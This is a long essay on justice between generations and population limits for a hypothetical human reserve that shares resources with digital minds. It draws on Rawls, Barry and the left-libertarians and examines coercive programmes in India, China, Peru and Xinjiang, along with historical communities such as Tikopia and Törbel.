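Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. In section 44 of *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), he extends the question to justice between generations. The people choosing know that they are contemporaries, but not which generation they belong to or whether their society is poor or rich. Rawls assumes that they care about at least their nearer descendants, and that they must pick a rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. They weigh what they would set aside for their children and grandchildren against what they would feel entitled to claim from their parents and grandparents.

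The result is the principle of just savings, which sets what each generation must leave the next so that just institutions last. Poor societies need to save only a little, and richer ones more. Once just institutions are secure and everybody can make real use of their basic liberties, the required net saving falls to zero. From then on, a generation only has to maintain those institutions and their material base, which includes knowledge and skills as well as machines.

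Rawls did not treat rising wealth as the aim. He thought that people in a just society might not be very rich, and that beyond some point wealth would probably get in their way. He also rejected the utilitarian approach to saving, because it could require heavy sacrifices from poor generations for the sake of later ones that were much richer or more numerous.

Rawls didn't write about human reserves, but his principle would allow each person's share of one to shrink as the population grows. Suppose ten billion founders have 100 units each, and just institutions need 40 units a person to pay for schools, courts and a decent income. The founders would then owe their successors enough for 40 units each. The population could grow to 25 billion before shares fell that low, which would take 92 years at 1% a year, and the fall alone would not be an injustice to anyone. A treaty that promised every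 newborn 100 units would give far more than Rawls thought one generation owes another.

In his later work, Rawls described the right principle as the one any generation would have wanted earlier generations to follow, according to *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (2024). People on a crowded reserve might wish their ancestors had had fewer children. But many of them would then never have been born, and this non-identity problem makes the test hard to apply to births.

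### Saving for a larger generation

A growing population has to save simply to stand still. If *K* is its stock of capital, and its numbers grow at a yearly rate *n*, capital per person stays constant only if people add

Δ*K* = *nK*

each year, besides replacing whatever wears out. A textbook from eCampusOntario derives this kind of condition from the Solow model, a standard account of economic growth. If a country's capital is worth four years of its income, population growth of 1% uses up 4% of income a year, and growth of 3% uses up 12%. When growth speeds up and people don't save more, new workers have less equipment than existing ones. Capital per worker then falls until the old rate of saving is enough to sustain it, as the National Academies' *Population Growth and Economic Development* explains.

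People can build machines and schools as fast as their population grows, but they can't create more land or matter. If ten billion founders share a trillion units of resources and their population grows by 1% in the first year, they would need ten billion more units to keep the same amount per person, and they would get none under a treaty that fixes the total.

They could still use less. Rawls counted leaving resources unused, and developing technology that conserves them, as forms of saving. Suppose the reserve yields a steady flow of energy, enough for 20 billion people to live at the minimum. The 10 billion founders and their descendants live at that minimum and store the rest without loss. At 1% growth, there are 20 billion people after 70 years. The stored energy then delays the shortage by only 57 years, by which time there are 35 billion people and the flow still supports only 20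 billion.

Better technology can make a fixed stock of resources go further, but not by 1% a year forever. So if the population of a reserve keeps growing, the duty to maintain just institutions becomes partly a duty about population size.

### Condominium and Procreatia

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls set out principles for relations between whole societies, which he called peoples. A people's government must take responsibility for its territory, the environment there and the size of its population. His reason, which resembles Hardin's point about an unmanaged commons, is that an asset tends to deteriorate unless somebody in particular has to look after it and bears the loss for failing to. A people that neglects its land, or outgrows it, may not make up for this by conquering its neighbours or moving into their territory without their consent.

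Rawls illustrated the point with two countries. In *Citizens in Appropriate Numbers*, Meijers (2017) calls them Condominium and Procreatia, names he takes from the British philosopher David Miller. Both countries are just and give women the basic elements of equal justice, and they start with equal wealth and fast-growing populations. In Condominium, women flourish in politics and business, and the population gradually stops growing. In Procreatia, it keeps growing because of religious and social values that women freely hold. Some decades later, Condominium is twice as wealthy as Procreatia.

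Rawls thought taxing Condominium to benefit Procreatia would be unacceptable, since both peoples were free to decide for themselves. Meijers disagrees. As a cosmopolitan egalitarian, he cares about inequality between individuals wherever they live, and he thinks the tax may be easy to accept.

Rawls's rule that a growing people can't claim land from a stable one protects humans living beside AI at least as much as it restrains them. Digital minds can multiply much faster than humans can, so without the rule they might soon have a claim to the human reserve. Many people would nonetheless cast humans as Procreatia, asking richer neighbours to support their large families.

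The rule is less attractive if the original division was unfair. Condominium and Procreatia start out equally wealthy, whereas humans might hold 0.01% of resources and digital minds the rest. Rawls didn't think unequal territory mattered much among real countries. He thought a people's wealth depends mainly on its political culture, and that hardly any society has too few resources to become just. His examples were Japan, which had done well with few resources, and Argentina, which had struggled despite having many.

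Rawls used that belief to answer the political theorist Charles Beitz, who wanted to compensate societies with poor natural resources. It wouldn't apply to people whose whole income came from a fixed stock, with machines doing all the work. Such people could tell the digital minds that they accept responsibility for their own numbers but not for the small size of their territory.

### Descendants who chose nothing

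Procreatia has outcome responsibility for its growth, meaning it must bear the results whether or not it is to blame for them. A woman born there after the population doubled also bears them, though she had no say in her grandparents' decisions.

Miller offers two models of how members of a group can share responsibility. In the like-minded group model, people share it because they have common aims and support each other in pursuing them, as members of a mob do. In the cooperative practice model, people who benefit from a common enterprise share its costs if they had a fair chance to influence its decisions. Workers who own a factory together might all have to pay for cleaning up its pollution, including those who voted for a cleaner process and lost. Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, argues that both models fail as accounts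 of collective responsibility, for nations or any other group. Even if they work for adults, neither seems to apply to a newborn, who hasn't joined a common project or influenced any decision.

In *National responsibility and global justice*, Miller (2008) also limits national responsibility, which he says depends on how far a people controls its own politics and on the outside constraints it faces. He adds that everyone should have the conditions for a minimally decent life, however their nation has behaved.

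Meijers thinks that holding people responsible for what their ancestors did is inconsistent with treating them as individuals. He instead defends Rawls's rule as an incentive. An employer may pay surgeons more to attract people to the job, without thinking that they deserve it. Similarly, governments have a reason to plan for population growth if they know their own people will bear its burdens. Brian Barry, another British philosopher, argued that open borders would weaken this reason, because a government could offset faster growth with faster emigration.

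The incentive works only if people care about their descendants and the government has some acceptable way of influencing births. It also works much better on a government than on a couple, who, like Hardin's herders, bear very little of the burden they impose on everybody. If the incentive fails, the people who suffer are those born too late to respond to it, which is a good reason to limit how much they can lose.

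### Too many and too few

Rawls himself was unsure how far his theory applied to population. Meijers quotes a 1974 letter to the economist Edmund Phelps in which Rawls doubts that it could fix an ideal number of people, but suggests that each nation could "adjust its population to its natural resources and endowments". From such scattered remarks, Meijers builds a fuller view out of five claims:

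1. A people's government is responsible for the size of its population and bears the consequences.
2. Justice doesn't require any ideal number of people.
3. A society may not aim for the greatest total or average well-being without regard to how it is distributed.
4. The environment and the economy must be able to meet everybody's basic needs indefinitely.
5. Population changes must be compatible with creating just institutions and keeping them going.

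The last two claims set upper limits. If basic needs take 20 units a person and just institutions take 40, a trillion-unit reserve could feed and house 50 billion people but maintain just institutions for only 25 billion. Between those figures nobody would starve, but people might lack the schooling or legal help they need to use their freedoms. Below 25 billion, Meijers's view permits many population sizes. He thinks a liberal theory shouldn't choose between a people that prefers large families and one that prefers wealth.

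A population can also be too small. Small communities can often meet their basic needs, but a complex society needs many kinds of specialist. Rapid growth or decline can also do damage, because a baby boom strains schools and a collapse in births leaves too few workers to look after the old. Machines that could teach and nurse would ease both problems, but a society would still need human voters, judges and monitors.

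One of Meijers's examples shows how much the view permits. Ten million people inherit a rich country and spend its wealth on champagne and fireworks, leaving enough to support only a million people. They also have so few children that the next generation numbers exactly a million. Everybody in that generation can meet their basic needs, so the spending doesn't violate his fourth claim. It violates the fifth only if the sudden fall in population wrecks the country's institutions. Otherwise, the spending is wasteful but not unjust. Founders of a human reserve could likewise use up most of its fuel, provided they had few enough children.

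Meijers grants that people who want equality between generations will reject this. But his view gives the poorest some protection against growth while they are alive. If a society can provide for a larger next generation only by taking from those who have least, and could avoid the growth by acceptable means, the growth is unjust unless those people agree to it. This protection covers everybody on a reserve where all have the same share, because they all count as having least.

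In his 1997 essay *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls wrote that families must raise citizens "in appropriate numbers", and Meijers concludes that families as well as governments have duties about population. But Rawls's theory puts basic liberties before other demands, so a government may not use some methods that would protect just institutions. A society could therefore have far too many births by its own standard of justice and no permissible way to prevent them.

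### Barry's fixed numbers

In *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, Barry (1997) asks for more than Rawls does. He thinks later people should have the opportunity to live as well as we do, by their own idea of a good life. They aren't responsible for the state of the planet they inherit, so it would be unfair to leave them a worse one.

Barry calculates this opportunity per person, but he does not require each generation to provide for however many people come next, because he treats population as a matter of responsibility. If future people let their numbers grow, he writes, "that is to be at their own cost". According to the lecture notes *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, people today must leave equal opportunities on the assumption that there will be no more people than there are now.

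Ten billion founders would therefore have to leave the equivalent of 100 units each for ten billion successors. If there were twenty billion successors instead, they would have 50 units each and no grounds for complaint. But the founders, not the successors, chose that number by having about four children per couple. The lecture notes raise a similar doubt about whether Barry wants people today to limit population growth or leaves that to people in the future.

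Meijers suggests the more consistent answer, that a generation that lets its population grow should save enough to maintain just institutions for the larger number. Barry's standard of equal opportunity would require more. The founders would have to leave their twenty billion successors the equivalent of two trillion units, but they have only one trillion. Unless technology made 50 units as useful as 100, they could comply only by not doubling their numbers. Read this way, Barry's view is much stricter than Rawls's, which would permit the same doubling because 50 units is still more than 40.

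Barry also accepted strict policies. According to the notes, he thought governments could slow growth through voluntary choice, above all by educating women and giving them rewarding work outside the home. But so many people were then under fifteen that the population would still double if every couple had two children. He concluded that a one-child limit would not be unjust to anyone alive, as long as it applied to everybody. That argument is weaker now, since the UN expects the world's population to rise by only about a quarter before it peaks. Caney, in *Environmental sustainability, population and intergenerational justice*, adds that nobody can assess one-child proposals without first deciding what people should have fair shares of, and what makes a society sustainable. Halving people's shares wrongs them if they are owed equal wealth, but it may not if they are owed equal well-being.

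### Equal shares of the natural world

Left-libertarians hold that people own themselves, but that everybody has an equal claim to the land and the minerals in it because nobody made them. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposes that people who hold natural resources pay their value into a worldwide fund, which would divide it equally. The estates of the dead would also go into the fund. Michael Otsuka, in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), lets people take unowned resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to acquire an equally good share, and he extends this condition to later generations.

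For Otsuka, shares are equally good if they give people the same opportunity for well-being. A generation that doubled its numbers on a fixed reserve would break his condition unless better technology made up the difference. Steiner denies that people who don't yet exist have rights against the living, so a child would acquire her claim only by coming into existence. Twenty billion people on a reserve with a trillion units would have 50 units each.

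Both views, however, are about natural resources in general, and neither gives any obvious reason to divide the human reserve equally and leave the rest of the universe to its present holders. If digital minds count as persons who own themselves, they and humans would all share in everything. Ten billion humans beside a trillion digital minds would hold just under 1% of all resources. If the human population doubled, humans would hold almost 2%, and each individual's share would shrink by only about 1%. Under this division, a human birth would create a claim on resources outside the human reserve.

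But a copy of a digital mind would also be entitled to an equal share, so digital minds could shrink every human's share as quickly as they could shrink an equal basic income. An equal-shares theory could avoid this by requiring whoever creates a new claimant to compensate everybody else, which is close to the duty that Vallentyne, another left-libertarian, assigns to parents. Humans would then also have to compensate others for their own population growth.

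| View | What ten billion founders with 100 units each must leave | If there are twenty billion successors | Claims on outside resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls, as Meijers develops him | at least 40 units for each successor | 50 each, which is just | only when just institutions become unaffordable |
| Barry | the equivalent of 100 units each for ten billion people | 50 each, at their own cost or the founders' fault | none for growth they chose |
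| Otsuka, within the reserve | an equally good share for each successor | unjust unless 50 units are as good as 100 | none |
| Equal shares of everything | an equal claim for every person, human or digital | an equal share of the whole | every birth and every copy adds one |

### Whether assistance reopens the claim

Rawls also gave just peoples a duty of assistance to "burdened societies", which lack the traditions, skills or resources to establish just institutions. The duty ends once such a society can manage its own affairs, even if it is still fairly poor. Rawls warned every country against having more people than its land and economy can sustain, but added that the duty to assist is "in no way diminished". Meijers therefore thinks that descendants who inherit too large a population should count as a burdened society.

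So even though the people on the reserve are responsible for their numbers, they have a claim on outsiders again when their population passes 25 billion and shares fall below 40 units. This claim is smaller than it would be under a treaty that promised everybody 100 units, and they can't use it to stay as rich as the founders.

The assistance may not stay small. Rawls expected it to be temporary, because a society could support itself once it had good institutions. But a reserve of 25 billion people growing at 1% a year would need another 10 billion units in the first year to keep everyone at 40 units. Within 70 years, outsiders would have given a second trillion units, as much as the original reserve. In practice, the duty of assistance would become a guarantee of 40 units per person.

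Rawls's remedy for population pressure was to give women equal justice, with education, property and political rights. Like Sen, he took Kerala as evidence that China's harsh limits on family size were unnecessary. But Procreatia already gives women equal justice, and its families are large because women want them to be. If Procreatia outgrew its land, Rawls would have no further remedy. Its neighbours would have to keep giving aid, make it depend on lower birth rates, or let Procreatia's just institutions fail. Rawls allowed donors to attach conditions that protect women's basic rights, but requiring women to have fewer children than they want could violate those rights.

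Digital minds might also not owe the duty at all. Rawls assigned it to peoples that have just or decent institutions and deal with one another as equals, and a trillion copies of a few programs might not form a people. Miller likewise gives nations the responsibility to help other nations in need, even when they did not cause the trouble. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, questions why only nations should have this responsibility. If it depends on the ability to help, digital minds with nearly all the world's resources would be the obvious helpers, whatever kind of group they formed.

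Assistance would also weaken the incentive that Meijers uses to justify national responsibility, since people who expect a rescue have less reason to plan. The loss should be limited, because a rescue at 40 units still leaves people with much less than 100. A reserve could keep more of the incentive by setting aside part of its stock for such a rescue while shares were still high. Its members would then feel the burden of growth before outsiders did, and a child born after the stock ran out would still have somebody to turn to.

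## What coercive population programmes did

On Rawls's theory, a people can have too many births and no permissible way to prevent them. Several twentieth-century governments believed their countries had too many births and used force to reduce them. India and China did so on the largest scale. An international court ruled on a smaller programme in Peru in March 2026.

### India's sterilisation targets

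In June 1975 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and imprisoned opponents. Her government also set sterilisation targets in almost every state. *Data on Sterilization* (2025), a reply from India's Ministry of Home Affairs to a member of parliament, reproduces the figures from the Shah Commission, an inquiry that the next government set up.

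Doctors in India performed 2.6 million sterilisations in 1975–76, against a target of 2.5 million. The government raised the target to 4.3 million for the following year, and doctors performed 8.1 million. Delhi had a target of 29,000 and reported 138,517. The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University, reports that doctors sterilised 1.7 million people in September 1976 alone, as many as in an average year of the previous decade.

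About three-quarters of the operations in 1976–77 were vasectomies. Officials rewarded people who agreed, penalised those who refused, and in some places used violence. The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation, and 548 complaints that doctors had sterilised unmarried people. The member of parliament also asked whether the records separate forced operations from voluntary ones, but the ministry gave no such breakdown, so these figures don't show how many of the 8.1 million people had agreed.

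Gandhi called an election in early 1977 and lost, partly because of anger about the sterilisations. Later governments focused on sterilising women instead. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* cites a 2015–16 national survey in which female sterilisation was 36% and male sterilisation was 0.3%.

### China's birth limits

China began compelling people to have fewer children about a decade before the one-child policy, as Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) show in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*. Under the 1970s campaign "later, longer, fewer", women in cities had to wait until 25 to marry, and couples had to leave at least four years between births. Urban families could have two children and rural families three. Local birth planning workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles and harassed those who became pregnant without permission until they agreed to an abortion.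 Fertility fell from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to about 2.8 at the end of the decade.

China's leaders wanted the birth rate to fall further. In 1980 Deng Xiaoping set a target of 1.2 billion people by 2000, according to The China Story's *Population and the Economy*. Song Jian, a missile scientist, calculated that China would have 4.3 billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each.

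China's government introduced the one-child policy in 1979 and 1980. In 1983, the worst year, doctors carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, and fitted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. Parents with too many children could lose 10 to 20% of their wages for between 3 and 14 years, and local authorities could bar the extra children from public schools, as Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019) record in *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China*.

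Resistance in the countryside led the government to relax the rule from 1984, and most rural couples whose first child was a girl could then have a second. Enforcement later tightened again under a "one-veto rule", which let the party deny promotion to an official who missed the local birth target, however well the local economy was doing.

### How many births China prevented

Chinese officials have long said the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte and his co-authors traced this figure to a study that the family planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. The study drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the gap between projected and actual births as births prevented, which came to 338 million. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, so that the one-child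 policy got all the credit.

Whyte and colleagues call the claim "entirely bogus". They compare China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory limits. Birth rates in those countries fell much faster than the straight-line projection. China's economy then grew faster than theirs, which would probably have reduced its births further.

Goodkind (2017) used the same 16 countries in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. China would have had 520 million more people in 2015 if its fertility had followed the average for those countries. This figure includes the children and grandchildren of people who were never born, so it keeps growing after the policy ends.

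| Comparison | Effect of the 1970s campaign | Effect of the one-child policy |
|---|---|---|
| Goodkind, 16 countries | about 120 million fewer people by 2015 | about 400 million fewer by 2015 |
| Goodkind, Vietnam | 360 million fewer by 2015 for both together | not separated |
| Wang and Cai, as Goodkind reports them | not estimated | about 100 million fewer births |
| Gietel-Basten and colleagues, weighted mix of countries | 85 million fewer people by the end of the 1970s | no significant effect |

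Goodkind obtained the 400 million by subtraction. He estimated how many people would have descended from the children the 1970s campaign prevented, and attributed the rest of the gap to the one-child policy. In *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) object that this method works only if fertility would otherwise have jumped from 2.8 to 4.6 in one year.

In a later reply, *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, Goodkind (2019) defends the claim that fertility would have rebounded to about four births per woman without the one-child limit. He gives four reasons: couples had postponed births, the break-up of collective farms made pregnancies harder to monitor, parents again needed children to support them in old age, and the government had just let people marry younger. The last reason is doubtful, because officials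 seem to have relaxed the marriage rules on the assumption that a one-child limit made late marriage unnecessary. Without the limit, they might have kept the old marriage ages.

The finding of no effect has problems too. Gietel-Basten and his co-authors used a statistical procedure to choose the countries that most resembled China in the 1970s, and South Korea accounted for three-quarters of the comparison. As Goodkind points out, South Korea was about two decades ahead of China economically and had one of the fastest fertility declines in the world.

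The one-child policy probably prevented some births, though probably far fewer than 400 million, and the evidence doesn't allow a much more precise estimate. The two sides agree about the 1970s, when most of the fall in fertility took place. Whyte and his co-authors have no doubt that coercion was the main cause of that fall, so China isn't an example of reducing fertility by persuasion.

### Kerala and Thailand

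Sen's example of persuasion was Kerala, where fertility had fallen to 1.8 children per woman by the early 1990s. The Shah Commission's figures make the example slightly less clear-cut, because Kerala also had sterilisation targets. It had about 4% of India's population and performed about 3% of the operations in the two Emergency years. But while the national number tripled in the second year, Kerala's rose by only a third and fell short of its target. Officials there seem to have put much less pressure on people.

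Goodkind objects that Kerala is a poor guide to what China would have done without limits, because Kerala's people were unusually well educated. This is a fair point about the number of births averted, but a weaker defence of compulsion, since a government can build schools, and China had already built many. Wang and colleagues show that by 1976 China's fertility was very low for such a poor country, but close to what other countries' experience would predict from its girls' secondary schooling and child mortality. They also point to Thailand, which had no compulsory limits and whose fertility has closely matched China's since the mid-1980s.

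### Trying to raise births again

China replaced the one-child limit with a two-child limit in 2016 and dropped its remaining restrictions in 2021. The two-child rule added about 744,000 births a year, or 4% of the total, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Fertility Decline Is Driven by What Women Want*.

China now pays parents 300 yuan (about $44) a month for each child under three. Xinhua's *China distributes childcare subsidies to over 25 million babies in 2026* (2026) puts the cost at about 110 billion yuan this year. The payments began in 2025. Births fell from 9.54 million in 2024 to 7.92 million in 2025, when 11.31 million people died, according to official figures reported by Caixin Global (2026). Asia Society's *De-escalation at Davos, backlash over Chinese “super embassy,” birthrates plunge* reports an estimated fertility rate of 0.96. One year is too short to judge a subsidy,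 and the comparison year, 2024, was a Year of the Dragon, which many Chinese parents consider lucky. In September 2026 the head of the National Health Commission promised cheaper childcare near people's homes and workplaces, according to People's Daily's *China to create more friendly environment for childbearing with better childcare services* (2026).

China's old birth limits make it harder for births to recover because they left fewer women of childbearing age, and they may also have reduced the number of children people want. Research described by the London School of Economics compared people born just before and just after 1980, and found that being an only child lowers the number of children a person considers ideal by 0.6 to 0.7. But fertility is also very low in South Korea and Taiwan, which never had a one-child policy, so China's would probably be low today even without the limits.

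### Peru and Xinjiang

Under President Alberto Fujimori, Peru ran a programme from 1996 to 2000 that sterilised mostly poor, rural and Indigenous women. Particle.news' *Inter-American Court Holds Peru Liable for Forced Sterilization Death in Fujimori-Era Program* reports that more than 314,000 women and 24,000 men were sterilised, some of whom may have consented.

In October 2024 the UN committee on discrimination against women ruled on a complaint by five women whom doctors had sterilised in 1996 and 1997. It found that Peru's forced sterilisation policy was sex-based violence and discriminated particularly against Indigenous, rural and poor women, as Scoop's *Fujimori Government’s Forced Sterilisation Policy Violated Women’s Rights* (2024) reports.

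The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave its first judgment on the programme on 5 March 2026. The case concerned Celia Ramos, a 34-year-old mother of three who died in 1997 after health workers pressured her into sterilisation. The court held Peru responsible for violating her rights to life, health, personal integrity, family life, information and equality, and ordered reparations, according to PILA's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights finds Peru responsible for death* (2026).

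For years, Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, could have one more child than Han Chinese. In 2017 the regional government gave every ethnic group the same limit, two children in cities and three in the countryside. It also tripled the fines for exceeding the limit and enforced it much more strictly. The UN human rights office reported in 2022 that Xinjiang's birth rate fell from 15.88 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019, with the steepest falls in mainly Uyghur areas. It also reported that doctors in Xinjiang performed 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people in 2018, compared with 32 in China as a whole.

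In official documents, the authorities treated breaches of the birth limits as a sign of religious extremism, for which they could send people to detention centres. Some women told the UN office that officials had forced abortions or intrauterine devices on them. The office had few such accounts but considered them credible, and it found credible indications that coercion had violated reproductive rights. China's government attributes the fall in births to urbanisation and modern attitudes, and notes that the Uyghur population grew from 10 million to 11.6 million between the censuses of 2010 and 2020. But most of that decade came before the crackdown, and gradual social change can hardly explain why births halved in two years.

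### Testing the features separately

These programmes went wrong in at least five ways. They used force on people's bodies, set quotas for officials, burdened people unequally, lacked consent and relied on false forecasts. A hypothetical human reserve with a two-child limit can help show which of these faults could be avoided. The limit applies to everybody, the members have approved it in a vote, and the government may enforce it only by charging a fee for each child after the second.

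Forced sterilisation would have been wrong even if every population forecast had been correct, and a food shortage in Peru would not have made its treatment of Ramos acceptable. A fee avoids this wrong unless it is so high that it pushes women into unwanted abortions. According to Goodkind, Chinese fines were typically two to seven years' income, whereas Vietnam, which adopted a two-child policy in the late 1980s, charged two to seven months' income.

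**Quotas for officials.** India rewarded officials for the number of operations, so sterilising an unmarried man counted as much as sterilising a father of six. China set targets for births, which matched the aim better, but officials whose careers depended on meeting them had reason to use force or hide children from the records. Kerala shows that a quota need not lead to either. A fee collector on the reserve would need no quota, but somebody would still be responsible for the total. If digital minds cut off supplies whenever humans exceeded the limit, the human government would face the same pressure as a Chinese official under the one-veto rule.

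**Unequal burdens.** In Xinjiang, the limit became equal on paper in the same year that enforcement became harshest, so an equal rule offers little protection by itself. The reserve would also need to publish who pays the fee and let people challenge it in court. Even with these safeguards and a fee that rose with wealth, women would probably still do most of the work of avoiding pregnancy.

**Lack of consent.** Patients have to consent to operations, and citizens should have a say in the laws that bind them. The Peruvian case was about patients' consent. The Center for Reproductive Rights, which helped bring the case, stresses in *Inter-American Court Finds Peru Guilty of Forced Sterilization* (2026) that the state must secure free and fully informed consent, above all for sterilisation. Indians could vote on their government's methods only afterwards, and Chinese citizens never could. The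 reserve's members would have voted, but people who lose a vote haven't consented to the result. Uyghurs make up less than 1% of China's population, so a free national vote could easily have gone against them.

Song's arithmetic was correct, but he assumed fertility would stay constant for a century just after it had halved in a decade. Later forecasts were also wrong. When the one-child limit ended, forecasters projected 14.33 million births for 2025, nearly twice the actual number, as Yi (2026) notes in *Can China reverse its demographic decline?* A fee doesn't improve forecasts, but a government can refund a fee, while it can't undo most of the procedures Chinese doctors performed in 1983. It can also wait to charge the fee until the population has grown.

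Waiting for actual population figures helps only if officials accept them. The 2000 census showed that Chinese fertility was well below replacement, but the family planning commission refused to believe it and warned that births might rebound. Its staff had a strong interest in that conclusion because their jobs depended on the limits. The leaders who introduced the one-child policy had said it would last about 30 years, and it lasted 35. On the reserve, an independent body should count the population, and the limit should lapse unless members renew it.

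### What defenders of population policy reply

Conly, who rejects forced abortion and sterilisation, can say that these abuses count against the methods, just as a country that beats confessions out of suspects should stop the beatings but may keep its criminal law. This is convincing for physical force but less so for the other features, because a government that has promised to keep births below a set number will be tempted to go further whenever gentler methods fall short. India relied on persuasion for years before the Emergency, and China's birth control campaigns were voluntary until about 1970.

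Many governments never set a limit on family size. Thailand and South Korea promoted family planning without one, and their fertility rates fell a long way. Both can be counted as successes for population policy, which includes contraception, schooling and advice as well as limits.

Chinese officials also credit the country's population policy with helping the economy grow. In 2014 *The Economist* ranked it fourth among the actions that had done most to slow global warming, estimating that it had prevented 1.3 billion tonnes of carbon emissions by 2005. The estimate relied on a Chinese foreign ministry claim that the policy had prevented 300 million births, so the reduction in emissions would be much smaller if the true number of births prevented was much lower.

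A full reserve would give defenders a better case than China had. Song's figure of four billion people was a projection, whereas anyone could check whether shares had fallen to the minimum. Fees might also work. Goodkind reports that Chinese parents in places with double the usual fines tended to have 0.3 to 0.4 fewer children. Officials there may also have been stricter in other ways, but a drop of that size would bring a population with 2.4 children per woman down to about replacement.

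Fees still wouldn't guarantee a particular number of births. Some couples will have a third child and be unable to pay, and the government can't turn the child away from school, as Chinese authorities did, without punishing somebody who broke no rule. If it enforces the limit only through fees, it has to accept some births above the limit. Tradable licences have the same weakness, because a couple can have a child without buying a licence. A government that insists on an exact population cap will eventually need stronger measures than charging money.

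## Communities that limited their own numbers

Some small communities lived for centuries on land they couldn't easily enlarge, and kept their numbers down without government birth targets. If they used methods that people would accept today, a human reserve might not need fees or licences. But the methods were often much harsher than a fee, and worked under conditions that a reserve might not share.

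### Choosing which children to raise

Tikopia is an extinct volcano in the Solomon Islands. It covers 4.6 square kilometres, and people have lived on it for about 3,000 years. The anthropologist Raymond Firth counted 1,278 inhabitants in 1929, according to the Solomon Islands Historical Encyclopaedia's *Tikopia Island*. They lived by gardening and fishing. Every orchard and garden belonged to a group of relatives who traced their descent through men, Firth writes in the encyclopedia entry *Tikopia*.

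In *We, the Tikopia* (1936), Firth reports islanders saying that they matched the size of their families to their orchards. They said that people with many children and few trees would steal food and end up killing each other. *Do three Pacific islands provide lessons for achieving a sustainable human population?*, by the Overpopulation Project, a group that campaigns for smaller populations, lists the islanders' methods. Couples practised withdrawal, and heads of families told some young men not to marry. Women ended pregnancies outside marriage by placing hot stones on their stomachs. A father could decide that a newborn should not live. The list also includes suicide, banishment and sea voyages in times of famine, though it seems a stretch to call a desperate person's suicide a method of population control.

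These practices probably helped slow population growth, but nobody can say by how much. By 1952 the population had risen to about 1,750, growing by 1.4% a year. At that rate, two people could have produced the population of 1929 in under 500 years, so growth must usually have been much slower. Storms, disease and war could also have slowed it. In Tikopian tradition, some groups slaughtered or expelled their neighbours in struggles over land.

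About half the islanders had become Christian by 1923, and Firth thought the mission was weakening the old checks. But Spillius's *Charts of Births, Abortions, Infanticide, Pregnancies* (1953) still records abortions and infanticide in the year to March 1953, when a cyclone had caused a famine. Tikopians then began to settle on other islands. By about 1980, the island's population had fallen to about 1,100, but the total number of Tikopians had grown, with about 1,200 more living elsewhere in the Solomons.

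Peasants in Tokugawa Japan (early seventeenth century to 1867) called infanticide *mabiki*, a word for thinning out seedlings. According to UC Press's summary of *Mabiki*, a 2013 book by the historian Fabian Drixler, couples in parts of eighteenth-century Japan raised only two or three children. Parents who killed a baby thought they were acting responsibly towards the children they chose to keep. Village registers generally left out babies who died before the yearly count, so Drixler has to infer the killings from patterns among the children who survived.

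As villages in eastern Japan shrank, their rulers put up posters that showed women who killed babies as she-devils, and offered parents money to raise more children. So parents were deciding how many children their own household should have, not holding the population at a limit imposed by the land, and together they went well below replacement. The habit eventually reversed. By 1925 women in the same region had nearly six children on average, where people had once thought four excessive. Forecasters who expect today's low fertility to last for centuries should probably take this reversal into account.

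Other Japanese villages limited claims on their common land. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom 1990) describes three of them, drawing on research by Margaret McKean. Rights to the mountain forests and meadows belonged to households, and a household couldn't split in two without the village's permission. Each household sent one adult to cut grass for winter fodder, and the villagers divided the harvest into equal heaps and drew lots for them. A couple with eight children got the same size heap as a couple with two. Japan's population grew by only about 3% between 1721 and 1846. Sharing by household may have contributed to this slow growth, but so may infanticide, late marriage and famine.

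### Waiting for land

The Swiss village of Törbel, which has about 600 people, adopted written rules for its common pastures and forests in 1483. An outsider who bought land there gained no right to use the commons. From 1517, no citizen could send more cows up the mountain in summer than he could feed through the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money. Ostrom reports that the land has stayed productive for centuries.

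The rules limited the number of cows rather than births, but villagers also married late. Netting's *Patterns of Marriage in a Swiss Alpine Village*, a study of marriages since the late seventeenth century, found that men first married at about 31 on average and women at about 28. A couple needed their own land to marry, and parents kept theirs until they died or retired. Five brothers who worked as mule drivers gave all their earnings to their father, who used the savings to build a large house. They all married on the same day in 1921, aged between 29 and 39.

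| When the parents married | Births per family | Children who reached 20 | Of these, never married | Children who left for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–49 | 3.84 | 1.86 | 22% | 0.06 |
| 1750–99 | 4.69 | 2.84 | 20% | 0.28 |
| 1800–49 | 4.88 | 3.09 | 29% | 0.79 |
| 1850–99 | 5.07 | 3.22 | 33% | 0.92 |
| 1900–49 | 5.66 | 4.46 | 30% | 2.38 |

In the early eighteenth century, child deaths as well as late marriage limited the village's population. Netting could trace only about half of the children born then to the age of 20, and many of the others had died. Once most children survived, late marriage and celibacy were no longer enough. Couples who married between 1900 and 1949 had an average of 3.13 children who also married, when two would have replaced them. Emigration removed most of the excess, leaving about two adults in the village for every couple. Global Geneva's *Törbel* describes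 the village's population as stable, but by then any such stability depended on emigration.

Netting attributes all this to inheritance and doesn't suggest that the villagers were aiming for a particular population size. Their custom also depended on deaths, since 44% of the men who married did so after their fathers had died. If medicine ended ageing, the heirs to a reserve might never inherit it.

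### Room for another colony

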